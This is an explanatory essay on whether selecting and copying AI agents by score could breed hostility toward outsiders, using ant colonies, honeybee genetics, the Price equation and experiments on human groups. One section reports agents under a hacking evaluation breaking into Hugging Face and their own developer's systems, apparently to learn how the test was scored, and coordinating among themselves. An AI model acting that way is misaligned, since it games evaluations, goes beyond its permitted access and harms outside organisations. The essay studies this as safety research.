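# Whether Selection over Populations of AI Agents Breeds Hostility toward Outsiders

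## The question and the argument behind it

The Argentine ant is a South American species that reached California more than a century ago and now lives there in enormous colonies called supercolonies. The largest runs for about 600 miles along the coast. According to the biologist Moffett (2019), a worker carried from one part of it to another joins the local labour force almost at once, but a worker that steps just over the border into a rival colony's territory dies. Near San Diego these borders are centimetres wide and kilometres long. For *When supercolonies collide*, Thomas, Payne-Makris and colleagues (2006) visited nine stretches of border every week for six months and watched the fighting. *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin* (Seethaler, 2006) reports that Thomas also collected the dead, and estimated from them that the battles around one of the smaller colonies,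 at Lake Hodges, killed at least 15 million workers during those six months.

Some methods of training artificial intelligence work in a loosely similar way. A developer runs many agents (programs that choose actions in an environment, often among other agents), sorts them into teams and scores the teams on a task. The developer then fills the next round with altered copies of the teams that did best and discards the rest. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) describes such a procedure for small foraging robots. Developers now also copy and discard language-model agents based on their scores. For instance, *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) clones an agent that dominates one kind of task and removes an agent whose score stays below the average for a long time.

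Could this kind of training produce agents that treat outsiders as the ants do? An outsider here is any agent or person outside the group or lineage under selection. Hostility means shutting out or harming others because they are outsiders, whether the hostile agent gains or loses by it. It could arise without anyone intending it. If agents that shut out outsiders happen to score better, copying spreads the habit, and the developer may see only that scores are rising.

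### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three principles. In the 1978 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes, individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Biologists call the expected number of offspring "fitness", which here does not mean strength or merit.

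The three conditions for natural selection don't depend on genes, and Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI agents. Agents can differ in their goals and in how well they plan. When a developer copies, customises or imitates an agent, the new version resembles the old one. More accurate or efficient versions are likely to spread faster.

Philosophers have found gaps in Lewontin's list, and one of those gaps matters for software. Samir Okasha points out that the parents with the most offspring must also be the parents whose offspring resemble them. Otherwise a trait can help its bearers multiply and still fail to spread. For example, a developer might copy a hostile agent many times and find no hostility a few rounds later because further training had removed it from the copies.

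Ant workers fit this scheme even when they are sterile. A sterile worker has a personal fitness of zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* notes, but whatever makes her fight can spread through the queen's reproducing offspring, who are her close relatives and probably carry the same heritable trait. Relatedness measures how much more likely another individual is to carry the trait than a random member of the population.

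Relatedness depends on how similar two agents are compared with a random member of the population. In the robot simulations of *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011), relatedness was 1 in groups of copies of a single robot and 0 in groups drawn at random from the whole population. So two agents built on the same language model are not related in this sense if every other agent in the population runs on that model too.

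An example in *Biological Altruism* shows why relatedness matters. Individuals meet once, in pairs. Two helpers get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. When a selfish individual meets a helper, the selfish one gets 20 and the helper gets nothing. If helpers make up half the population and pairs form at random, a helper averages 5.5 and a selfish individual 12.5, so helping dies out. If the payoffs stay the same but everyone meets only its own type, a helper gets 11 and a selfish individual 5, so helping takes over.

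In group-level selection, whole groups survive or leave copies according to how the group performs. Darwin suggested in 1871 that it could explain why people sacrifice themselves for their tribe, since a tribe with many such members would beat most others. The standard objection, which Richard Dawkins named "subversion from within", is that a free-rider in a group of helpers does better than its companions and spreads through the group long before the group dies or multiplies. Biologists largely gave up on group selection in the 1960s for this reason. A revised form has since come back. In most if not all cases it is mathematically equivalent to an explanation based on relatedness, though supporters of the two still argue about how they fit together. A software developer can avoid the problem by building each team from clones of one agent, as Waibel and colleagues did in two of their four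 procedures, because this leaves no free-riders inside the team for selection to favor.

### One round with four agents

Population-based training is the clearest example of copying by score. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a way to tune the training process. A neural network has weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how large each adjustment should be. The method trains many networks in parallel and periodically compares each one's score with the others'. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls this score "fitness". If a network is doing badly, the method replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one, a step that Jaderberg and colleagues call "exploit". It then alters the copied hyperparameters slightly,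 which they call "explore", and training resumes.

In an invented example, four agents, A, B, C and D, earn points by finishing jobs in a shared environment. Without interference, they would score 58, 61, 55 and 54. But A has developed a habit of taking jobs from D. A gains 14 points from this and D loses 16, so the scores are 72, 61, 55 and 38. Because D is last, it replaces its weights and settings with A's, then changes the size of its training adjustments from 0.0010 to 0.0012. When training resumes, two of the four agents have the habit.

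The Price equation, a general formula for how traits change in frequency, gives the same answer. When copies are faithful it reduces to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is 1 for an agent with the habit and 0 for one without, and $w$ is the number of places the agent fills in the next round. Here $w$ is 2, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 1, and the covariance is 2/4 − 1/4 = 1/4. The habit's share of the population rises by a quarter, from a quarter to a half.

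In this round, D inherited what A had learned during training, because copying a network also copies its learned habits. Ants have no counterpart to this, since a queen passes on her genes but none of her workers' experience of battle.

The developer could instead copy teams. A and D form one team, B and C form the other, and the team with the higher total replaces the team with the lower total.

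| What A does | A and D | B and C | Team copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 58 + 54 = 112 | 61 + 55 = 116 | B and C |
| Takes jobs from D, its team-mate | 72 + 38 = 110 | 61 + 55 = 116 | B and C |
| Takes jobs from B, an outsider | 72 + 54 = 126 | 45 + 55 = 100 | A and D |
| Pays 5 points to cost B 16 | 53 + 54 = 107 | 45 + 55 = 100 | A and D |

When A robs its team-mate, it has the highest score of the four agents but still disappears because its team lost. When it robs B, its team wins and is copied. In the last row, A attacks B and gains nothing. Its team ends up with fewer points than if A had left B alone, but still wins because B's team loses even more. The attack helps A's team only if the developer compares the teams with each other. If the developer instead kept every team that scored above 110, attacking B would eliminate A's team by lowering its score from 112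 to 107. Robbing B would still keep the team in the population, with a score of 126.

These numbers were chosen to illustrate the point, and the example depends on agents being able to affect one another's scores, which they often cannot do. When Jaderberg and colleagues used the method to tune machine-translation systems, no system in the population could gain at another's expense by lowering its score.

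### The five premises

Hendrycks gives an early version of the argument, in which group selection brings "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness", as in chimpanzees, and AI systems are more likely to count other AI systems as members of their group than to count people. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton are more specific about the conditions in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. In an appendix on human animosity toward outgroups, they say the machine learning equivalent would be training among many agents with some group structure, including a counterpart of relatedness, and with either scarce resources or scoring of groups against each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that competitive training could select for undesirable dispositions that are largely independent of an agent's immediate goal. The full argument runs as follows.

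1. Selection acts on groups of agents, or on agents compared with each other.
2. The agents can tell insiders from outsiders.
3. Excluding or harming outsiders raises the score on which selection acts.
4. Nothing else in training selects against doing so.
5. The trait persists toward outsiders whom the agents meet after training, including people.

Therefore such training breeds hostility toward outsiders.

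All five conditions have to hold in the same training run, so it isn't enough to find team selection in one system and an advantage to robbing strangers in another. A hostile variant also has to appear in the first place, and its copies have to inherit the hostility. Macé and colleagues point out that a system trained to imitate people may pick up their vengefulness, so a hostile agent is not by itself evidence that selection made it hostile.

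Ants suggest the hypothesis but do not prove it, because whatever holds the conditions together in a colony (a territory to defend, a shared smell, no breeder interfering) is absent from a training run unless a developer's choices introduce something similar. Not all ants go to war, either. In Smithsonian magazine's *When It Comes to Waging War*, Moffett describes trap-jaw ants in Costa Rica that live a few dozen to a hollow twig and walk to another twig when neighbours cause trouble.

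Premise 1 is false for a system that scores each agent separately against a fixed standard, which is why Macé and colleagues recommend absolute over relative scoring. It is also false where agents compete but nobody copies, discards or alters them based on the result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that competitive pressure can exist where adaptation is impossible. For example, two trading programs that never change may compete for every sale without undergoing selection.

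Premise 2 requires a recognition cue, a perceptible mark that separates insiders from outsiders. Ants use scent. An agent might use a label, an opening move or just the fact that another player is on the other side of the board. Without any such mark, the premise fails. Helping relatives doesn't require recognition, since relatives tend to live close together and an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help them. Harming only outsiders is harder without recognition, because an agent that attacks indiscriminately in a mixed crowd also hits its own side.

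Premise 3 depends on calculations like those in the table, and hostility does not always give the higher score. Outsiders may have help to trade, or an agent may lose more in a fight than it could win. The task may also give an agent no way to affect anyone else's score, in which case hostility gains nothing and selection does not favor it.

Most of the open disagreement concerns premise 4. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals evolved a drive to grab resources because they had to compete for them, while developers select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and, if anything, too eager to please. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry grants that Darwinian selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures and works just as well in software, but he does not expect AI to become selfish and aggressive. Dog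 breeding makes this plausible, since a breeder who wants docile dogs can refuse to breed from the ones that bite. In contrast, researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research and two partner institutions warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, and that selection for cognitive capacity may erode human control over them.

The appeal to usefulness does not rule out hostility toward outsiders. An agent can be useful to its user and very hostile to the user's rivals, just as people have bred dogs for guarding as well as for companionship. Premise 4 is false when something in training penalises harm to third parties, but rewarding service to the user does not by itself create that penalty.

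Premise 5 extends the argument beyond training, and theory gives less guidance on it than on any other premise. According to Macé and colleagues, predicting an agent's final goals from its training requires knowing what rough motives the training instils along the way and how those motives settle into lasting goals. They are not confident that anyone can do either. A habit of robbing the other team might generalise to all strangers, or it might stay tied to the game in which the agent learned it. Later training might also remove it. Inferring hostility toward people is a larger step still. Hendrycks reasons that AI systems are far more closely related to one another than to humans, so kin selection would turn them against us. But relatedness affects which traits spread during selection, and is little help in predicting how a finished agent will classify a kind of being that was never in the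 population. The agent might group people with the rival team or with whoever sets its tasks.

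## What counts as hostility toward outsiders

An outsider can fare badly in several ways, not all of which involve hostility. Biologists usually classify social behaviour by its effects on the actor and the recipient. In the scheme laid out in *War and peace*, a paper on social interactions in infections, an act is mutually beneficial if both gain, selfish if the actor gains and the recipient loses, altruistic if the actor loses and the recipient gains, and spiteful if both lose. The scheme does not account for who the recipient is, so an ant that kills a stranger gets the same label as one that kills a nestmate. A definition of hostility toward outsiders therefore needs to include a third party.

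### Payoffs to three parties

In a hypothetical example, an agent meets one insider and one outsider, and can do a joint job with each that earns each partner 3 points.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Agent | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Does both jobs | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Favouritism | Does both jobs, then gives the insider 1 of its own points | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Exclusion | Works with the insider and refuses the outsider | 3 | 3 | 0 |
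| Exploitation | Works with the insider and takes 4 points from the outsider | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Spite | Works with the insider and pays 1 point to destroy 4 of the outsider's | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Incompatibility | Tries both jobs, but the outsider uses different signals and their job fails | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Exclusion, exploitation and spite are the three kinds of hostility. Favouritism is not hostile, because the outsider still gets its full 3 points and the insider's extra point comes from the agent. Incompatibility is not hostile either, but it produces the same scores as exclusion, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a team refuses strangers or can't understand them.

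Exclusion leaves the outsider with 0 points, the same as if it had never met the agent, whereas spite would leave it with less. Exclusion may still look like spite, because the excluding agent gives up 3 points and the outsider misses out on 3.

Whether an act is spiteful also depends on how one measures its effect on the actor. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) calls a harmful act spiteful only if it reduces the number of the actor's own offspring that survive to adulthood. For example, earlier theorists suggested that some animals spitefully hold territories larger than they need, since a bigger territory is harder to hold and deprives the neighbours. Patel and colleagues reanalysed the model and found that the behaviour is selfish, because the neighbours have fewer offspring and the holder's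 own offspring therefore face less competition for space.

The same ambiguity arises when a developer copies agents by score. In the earlier example with four agents, A loses points by attacking B, but the attack gets A's team copied. The attack is spite if we count points but selfishness if we count copies, because A would have disappeared without it. The table counts points, which an observer can read from a single run without knowing how the developer selects agents.

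### The membership swap

All of these definitions can be applied without knowing what an agent feels, or whether it feels anything. To test for hostility toward outsiders, researchers can hold the agent's gain fixed, change only whether the other party belongs to its group, and see whether the agent treats that party differently. An agent that robs whoever is nearest, regardless of group, may be dangerous, but it is not hostile to outsiders in particular.

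The four-agent example contains such a swap, because A earns the same 14 points whether it takes jobs from its team-mate D or from the outsider B. If A takes jobs from B but not from D, it is hostile by this test.

A is only serving its team when it robs B, since robbing B raises the team's total and robbing D lowers it. That is why robbing B counts as exploitation. To find out whether A would also harm B with no gain to its team, the developer could let A choose between 14 points from unclaimed jobs and 14 points from B's jobs. If A prefers B's jobs even when they yield only 13 points, it is giving up a point to harm B.

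Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, gave German football fans a similar choice. Each fan was on a team of three supporters of one club and faced three supporters of the same club, another club or a bitter rival. A fan could keep €40, put it into a pool that helped only the fan's team, or put it into a pool that helped the team just as much and also took money from the other side. In this version, 56% chose the harmless pool and 23% the harmful one. The choice did not depend on which club the other side supported, so the 23% is poor evidence of hostility toward rival clubs.

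In another version, no pool did any harm, and fans could help either their own team alone or both sides, at the same cost to themselves. Overall, 35% withheld the free help from the other side, but 60% of those facing a bitter rival did. Weisel and Böhm then repeated the study with students who supported German political parties. When the other side supported the far-right NPD, 85% of those who contributed anything withheld the free help. In the version with a harmful pool, about half of the contributors facing NPD supporters chose to harm them. A test that offers only chances to attack can therefore miss most of the hostility.

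The order of the trials matters too. According to *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, people are less inclined to harm the other group after they have had a chance to help it. Such order effects are easier to avoid in software than in people, because a developer can restart an agent from the same saved state before every trial.

### Finding a baseline

Swapping an insider for an outsider shows whether an agent treats them differently, but not whether it is giving insiders extra or withholding something from outsiders. An agent that gives insiders 10 points and outsiders 5 could be doing either. Researchers have long disagreed about how favoring insiders relates to hostility toward outsiders. William Sumner held in 1906 that loyalty to one's own group goes with contempt for others, and Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that loyalty does not require contempt.

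Abbink and Harris (2019), in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, separated the two with a neutral party. In 2010 they recruited students in Bangkok who supported the Red Shirts, the Yellow Shirts (rival political movements, then in bitter conflict) or neither. Each student divided 15,000 baht, about $500, among the three groups and themselves. If $x$ is the amount a group receives, then

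$$\underbrace{x_{\text{own}} - x_{\text{rival}}}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{(x_{\text{own}} - x_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{favouritism}} + \underbrace{(x_{\text{neutral}} - x_{\text{rival}})}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

Among Yellow supporters, 66% gave more to their own group than to the neutral students, and 52% gave less to the Reds than to the neutral students. Among Red supporters, the figures were 56% and 45%. In other sessions, Abbink and Harris called the two camps only "group A" and "group B". More than half of each group still favoured their own, but only 8% of one group and 5% of the other gave less to the opposing group than to people in neither group. A label was enough to produce favouritism, but discrimination was common only where there was a real conflict. Abbink and Harris also cite a meta-analysis of 212 studies, which found that people typically cooperate with members of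 another group no less than with strangers whose group they don't know.

The Bangkok experiment holds the actor's gain nearly fixed. Students got back about a twentieth of whatever they gave their own group, so a little of the favouritism could be self-interest. They gained nothing from money given to the rivals or the neutral students, so the measure of discrimination is cleaner. The recipients also could not respond. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* explains that in games where the other player can respond, people may be generous because they expect something in return. An agent that helps insiders only because they repay it is responding to a difference in gain, which the swap is supposed to remove.

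There may be no neutral party whose treatment can serve as a baseline for judging how an agent treats outsiders. If the agent treats everyone outside its lineage the same way, a supposedly neutral stranger is another outsider, and comparing the two would show no discrimination however badly the agent behaved. In that case, it is safer to compare what the outsider ends up with to what it would have had if the agent had been absent.

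### Hard cases

When honeybees sting a bear, they harm an outsider, but no bear is a nestmate, so nobody can swap its membership. Researchers can come close by using an object that has no membership at all. Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, moved a black suede flag up and down in front of hives, and the bees stung it. It seems that a large moving object near the entrance is enough, so stinging a bear is defence against a threat. (Guard bees do little of this stinging themselves. In one simulated attack fewer than 3% of them stung, and their exact role is still unclear.)

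A guard bee's treatment of a bee from another hive is much closer to hostility. The guard compares the visitor's scent with its own colony's, lets nestmates in and attacks strangers. But the colony can also gain more from attacking a stranger than a nestmate, because the stranger may have come to steal honey. Colonies post more guards when robbing increases, so guarding responds to the threat as well as to membership.

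In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so an agent that beats every opponent produces payoffs like those of exploitation, whether or not it is hostile to outsiders. Researchers can test this by replacing the opponent with a copy of the agent or a team-mate, while keeping the reward for winning the same. If the agent plays just as hard, it is only competitive. If it plays less hard, it is treating insiders and outsiders differently, and games against an unlabelled opponent of equal strength would help show whether it is sparing insiders or punishing outsiders.

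A team may work well together but fail with strangers because its signals differ from theirs. For example, one warehouse robot might flash a light twice to mean "I'll take the left shelf", while a newcomer reads two flashes as "stop". The developer can test whether the signals are the problem by teaching them to the newcomer while still labeling it a stranger. If the work then goes smoothly, the problem was incompatibility, but if the robots understand the newcomer and still refuse to work with it, they are excluding it.

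Hostility is harder to tell from incompatibility when the signal a team uses to coordinate also identifies its members. For example, a team may cooperate with anyone who flashes twice because that is how it recognises its members. A stranger taught the signal would then pass for an insider, and a hostile team would look merely incompatible. A better test for such a team is a task that needs no signals, such as leaving a shared charging point free when finished. If the team does this for its members but not for strangers, misunderstanding can't explain the difference.

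Finally, an agent may give insiders more without taking anything from outsiders. This is favouritism if outsiders still get the ordinary level of cooperation, and exclusion if they get none of what insiders receive. But if the agent is dividing a fixed stock, every extra unit for an insider is one that an outsider can't have, so generosity within the group directly harms outsiders, as Abbink and Harris point out. Whether favouritism is harmless therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent.

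### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which involved the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part. Their main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

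The agents coordinated to harm an outside organization, but there is little sign that they attacked Hugging Face because it was an outsider. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the wider collective. None of the motive categories concerned Hugging Face's status as an outsider. These counts are rough, since an AI system produced them and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect them in detail. The agents also broke into a system run by OpenAI, their own developer, so they did not attack only outsiders.

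Group membership may have mattered more to how the agents helped each other than to their attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes agents that risked failing their own tests to get information for the others, and calls this "peer altruism". Researchers use the term "parochial altruism" for sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. To establish the hostility, someone would have to offer the agents the same information on a system belonging to their peers, with the same harm to its owner, and see whether they left it alone. Without that comparison, the attack has the payoffs of exploitation, but we can't say it was hostility toward outsiders.

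### Matching evidence to each kind of hostility

Outsiders may score worse around a team because the team fails to coordinate with them or chooses more skilled partners, so low scores alone can't establish exclusion. Establishing it requires replacing an insider with an outsider who knows the team's conventions and would be just as good a partner.

Evidence of exploitation must show that the agent takes things from outsiders that it leaves alone when insiders hold them, and that the agent or its group benefits. Removing the benefit is a useful further check, since an agent that attacks only for gain should then stop.

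A language-model agent's stated reasons can suggest which swap to try, but they can't replace the swap, because an agent might treat outsiders worse without mentioning their membership, or mention it and still treat everyone alike.

Spite is the hardest to establish, because the observer has to rule out every benefit to the attacker, including later ones. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* gives this as one reason why biologists have so few accepted examples. The Prisoner's Delight, a game described in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, removes the immediate benefit. Each of two players can give up $c$ to take away the benefit $b$ that the other would get from a normal interaction. Harming the other player leaves a player $c$ worse off, whatever the other does. An agent that harms everyone in this game may have misunderstood the rules, but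 one that harms only outsiders has shown spite, provided that the harm can't bring it a later reward. That is difficult to guarantee with animals, but with software a developer can play a single round, end the run and make sure that nothing ranks the players' scores against each other.

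## How selection on whole colonies changes aggression

When an animal attacks a honey bee colony, some workers fly out, sting the attacker and die. These workers leave no offspring, but a readiness to sting can still spread if colonies whose workers sting readily produce more new colonies than others do. The Price equation, which appeared in its simplest form in the example with four agents, can separate the effect of this difference between colonies from the effect of changes within each colony.

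### Selection between colonies and within them

For a trait that each individual either has or lacks, *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the change in its frequency as

$$\Delta \bar{p} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, p_i)}_{\text{between colonies}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta p_i)}_{\text{within colonies}}$$

The subscript $i$ labels a colony, and $p_i$ is the share of its members with the trait. The colony's relative fitness, $w_i$, is the number of offspring it leaves per member, divided by the average for the whole population. $\Delta p_i$ is the trait's share among the colony's offspring minus its share among their parents. Cov is the covariance across colonies, which is positive when colonies with more of the trait leave more offspring. E is the average across colonies, and $\Delta \bar{p}$ is the change in the trait's share in the whole population. This form of the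 equation applies to colonies of equal size.

George Price published the idea in 1972 and W. D. Hamilton developed it in 1975. According to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), essentially all modern discussion of group selection derives from their work. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* defines group selection as the between-group covariance. By that definition, group selection occurs whenever the number of offspring a colony leaves correlates with the trait, even if no colony dies or divides.

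Suppose there are two colonies of ten bees. Unlike in a real hive, every bee breeds and its offspring take after it. Some bees fight off intruders. Fighters protect the food, so each bee has half an offspring for every fighter in its colony, but a fighter has one fewer offspring than it otherwise would.

| | Colony 1 | Colony 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
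| Offspring per fighter | 3 | 0 | |
| Offspring per non-fighter | 4 | 1 | |
| Total offspring | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Fighters' share, parents | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Fighters' share, offspring | 75% | 0% | 60% |

Fighters lose ground in both colonies but rise from 50% to 60% of the population, because four fifths of the new bees come from the colony that had more fighters. The average bee leaves 2 offspring, so the colonies' relative fitnesses are 3.2/2 = 1.6 and 0.8/2 = 0.4. The two parts of the equation are then

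$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,p_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6)(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.6)(-0.3) = 0.18$$

$$\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta p_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.6)(-0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4)(-0.20) = -0.08$$

and their sum is the observed rise of 0.10. If each colony had five fighters instead, the covariance would be zero and the fighters' share would fall from 50% to 37.5%. Fighting would be just as useful to a colony as before, but neither colony would have more of it than the other.

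So the outcome depends on how alike the members of a colony are. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) measures this by $r = V_a/V_t$, where $V_t$ is the variance of the trait across all individuals and $V_a$ is the variance of the colony averages. A trait that helps the colony and hurts its bearer holds steady when

$$s_a r = -s_w(1-r)$$

where $s_a$ is the strength of selection among colonies and $s_w$ is its strength within them. In the example, $V_t$ is 0.25 and $V_a$ is 0.09, so $r$ is 0.36. The strengths of selection are 2 among colonies and −0.5 within them, so fighters break even at $r = 0.2$ and spread at anything higher. This $r$ corresponds to relatedness in the theory of kin selection. It equals 1 when every member of a colony is of the same type, as in a team that a developer builds from clones of one agent, and then the within-colony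 part disappears.

*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* found a similar break-even point in experiments. The cooperators destroy themselves, so their share shrinks in any mixed group. They could persist if subgroups averaged fewer than about 1.5 individuals, because most subgroups then contained only one type.

The Price equation is an identity: it is true of any population and doesn't explain why one colony outbreeds another.

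### When only the queen breeds

In the two-colony example, non-fighters gain on fighters because they leave more offspring. That advantage disappears when the workers are sterile. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, model a population of colonies, each with one breeding queen and any number of sterile workers. The within-colony part of the equation is then zero, so the whole change due to selection is the covariance between a colony's expected fitness and its queen's genes.

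Biologists often describe a colony as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness. In 2009, Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen justified this description for groups of clones, and partly for groups that suppress all internal competition, but they assumed that the members were interchangeable. Twyman and Gardner extend the proof to colonies with castes, such as those of ants and bees, by matching statements about selection with statements about an imaginary agent that chooses the colony's behaviour.

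Gene frequencies stay the same and no new variant can invade if and only if every colony does as well as any colony could. If all colonies fall equally short of the best, gene frequencies stay the same for now, but a better variant could spread if it appeared. If colonies differ in success, genes associated with the more successful colonies become more common. None of this requires colonies to have aims or to reach the best behaviour.

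These results hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both control the colony's behavior. When the workers' genes have some control, the workers must be related to the queen, because otherwise she can't pass on the genes behind an improvement. Any relatedness above zero is enough, which helps explain how queens in many species could later evolve to mate with several males, even though this makes the workers less alike genetically.

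The proof fails if workers breed or if a colony has several breeding queens, because competition inside the colony then returns. This is a serious restriction, since colonies in which one queen does all the breeding are rare and have been described only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species, workers can lay eggs that develop into males. The within-colony part of selection is therefore small but not zero in many real colonies.

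The model also assumes that colonies do not interact, an assumption that matters more for hostility toward outsiders. A colony's expected fitness depends only on its own behaviour, apart from a scaling that keeps the population constant, so the theory does not cover colonies that raid their neighbours. The proof gives biologists a reason to expect behaviour that serves the colony, but it does not establish whether harming other colonies serves it.

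### Stinging in nine Puerto Rican colonies

If selection acts on colonies, colonies should differ genetically in how aggressive they are. Avalos, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic regions influencing aggressive behavior in honey bees*, tested this on Africanized honey bees in Puerto Rico, which descend from African and European bees that interbred in the Americas. They moved 13 colonies of about 16,000 to 20,000 bees each to a single research station, so that their surroundings would not explain differences in their behaviour. Nine colonies remained after they excluded two that had no queen, one that had apparently divided during the study, and one whose workers did not seem to be the queen's daughters.

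The researchers hung black suede patches 21 centimetres from the hive entrance and struck the lid 40 times with a piece of cinder block. Many of the colonies were so gentle that a milder disturbance would not have brought out enough stingers. For two minutes they collected bees as they stung, and called these bees soldiers. They then dusted talcum powder on the bees still coming out, and later caught dusted bees returning with pollen. These bees had presumably noticed the attack and foraged anyway.

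Avalos and colleagues sequenced nine or ten soldiers and nine or ten foragers from each colony, 177 bees in all, and compared them at about three million points where the DNA varied. They also scored each colony's aggression by combining the number of stings left in the suede with a rating, made during an inspection two weeks later, of how much the bees ran, hung from the comb, flew and stung.

No single genetic variant was significantly more common in soldier bees than in foragers. But for 1,172 variants, the frequency in a colony correlated closely with that colony's aggression score. The foragers' genes predicted the score about as well as the soldiers' genes. So bees in an aggressive colony tended to carry the same variants whether or not they stung. Avalos and colleagues conclude that the group's genes matter more than a bee's own genes in her decision to sting.

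Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for, was 0.63 for colony aggression (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.31 for individual aggression (0.03 to 0.56). This gap may overstate the difference in genetic influence. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the colony score draws on the behaviour of many bees, while the individual measure records only whether one bee stung on one occasion. A noisier measurement would produce a lower heritability even if genes were equally important at both levels, and Avalos and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the gap.

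Nine colonies are very few for a search through three million variants, so the frequencies of some variants will match the colonies' aggression scores well by chance. When the researchers allowed for the strongest variant, most of the others turned out to be closely correlated with it. They think that one or a few variants affect colony aggression and that the rest are coincidences. Their best candidate is a region of chromosome 7, which also showed strong signs of recent selection in a separate sample of bees. The failure to find variants for individual aggression is also weak evidence, because 177 bees are too few to detect many genes with small effects.

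The study also measured only aggression toward an imitation of a large animal, using a blow to the hive roof and a piece of suede. It did not test responses to bees from other hives. A colony that readily stings suede may or may not fight hard against its neighbours, and only a membership swap could show whether it does.

### How Africanized bees became gentle

The bees in that study were unusual because Africanized bees are notorious for attacking people. *Signals of Ancestry-Specific Selection in Gentle Africanized Honey Bees* (Genetti and Corbett-Detig, 2025) traces their history to 1957, when 26 African queens escaped from a breeding programme south of São Paulo. Their descendants interbred with European bees, spread through the Americas and reached Puerto Rico in 1994. By 2006, after only about twelve generations, the island's Africanized bees were roughly as gentle as European ones,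 according to *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour* (Avalos, Pan and colleagues, 2017).

*Gentle Africanized bees on an oceanic island* (Rivera-Marchand, Oskay and Giray, 2012) measured the change in defensiveness among Africanized bees in Puerto Rico. On a scale where higher scores mean more defensive behaviour, their colonies averaged 6.1, compared with 5.1 for Italian colonies on the island and 11.8 for Africanized colonies in Mexico. When someone waved a leather patch in front of a disturbed hive, the Puerto Rican bees took an average of 57 seconds to sting it. Africanized bees in other studies had taken between 1.5 and 11.3 seconds. The Puerto Rican bees killed four people in the first four years after they arrived and nobody in the last ten years studied. Newspaper reports of attacks fell a hundredfold, though this may be partly because people learned to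 keep away.

People may have caused much of the change. Genetti and Corbett-Detig report that soon after the bees arrived, the local government adopted a plan to quickly destroy aggressive hives. Destroying a hive removes the queen and all the offspring she would have had, so this is selection on whole colonies.

A rough calculation suggests that destroying some aggressive hives could make them rare within twelve generations. Suppose half the hives are aggressive, and without interference an aggressive hive would leave 1.2 daughter colonies and a gentle one 0.8. Aggressive hives would then make up 60% of the next generation. If inspectors instead destroy half of the aggressive hives before they divide, aggressive hives leave an average of only 0.6 daughter colonies. Their share drops to 43% after one generation and to about 3% after twelve. This assumes that daughter colonies always behave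 like the mother colony. Real change would be slower because queens mate with males from elsewhere.

The government's plan was one of several things that set Puerto Rico apart. Avalos, Pan and colleagues propose three causes acting together. The island is more densely populated than anywhere else in the Americas where Africanized bees live, so people probably destroyed aggressive colonies more often. The sea kept aggressive colonies from escaping and new swarms from arriving. And the island lacks the major predators that attack bee colonies on the mainland, so colonies gained less from aggression.

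Rivera-Marchand and colleagues add that defence takes workers away from foraging, which could be especially harmful on an island with limited food. They also consider explanations that don't require selection for gentleness. The first bees to arrive might have carried unusually many European genes, or they might have mated with European bees already on the island, and gentleness could then have spread by chance. But the bees kept other African traits, including small wings and resistance to *Varroa* mites, a common parasite. If European genes had simply diluted the African ones, those traits should have faded too.

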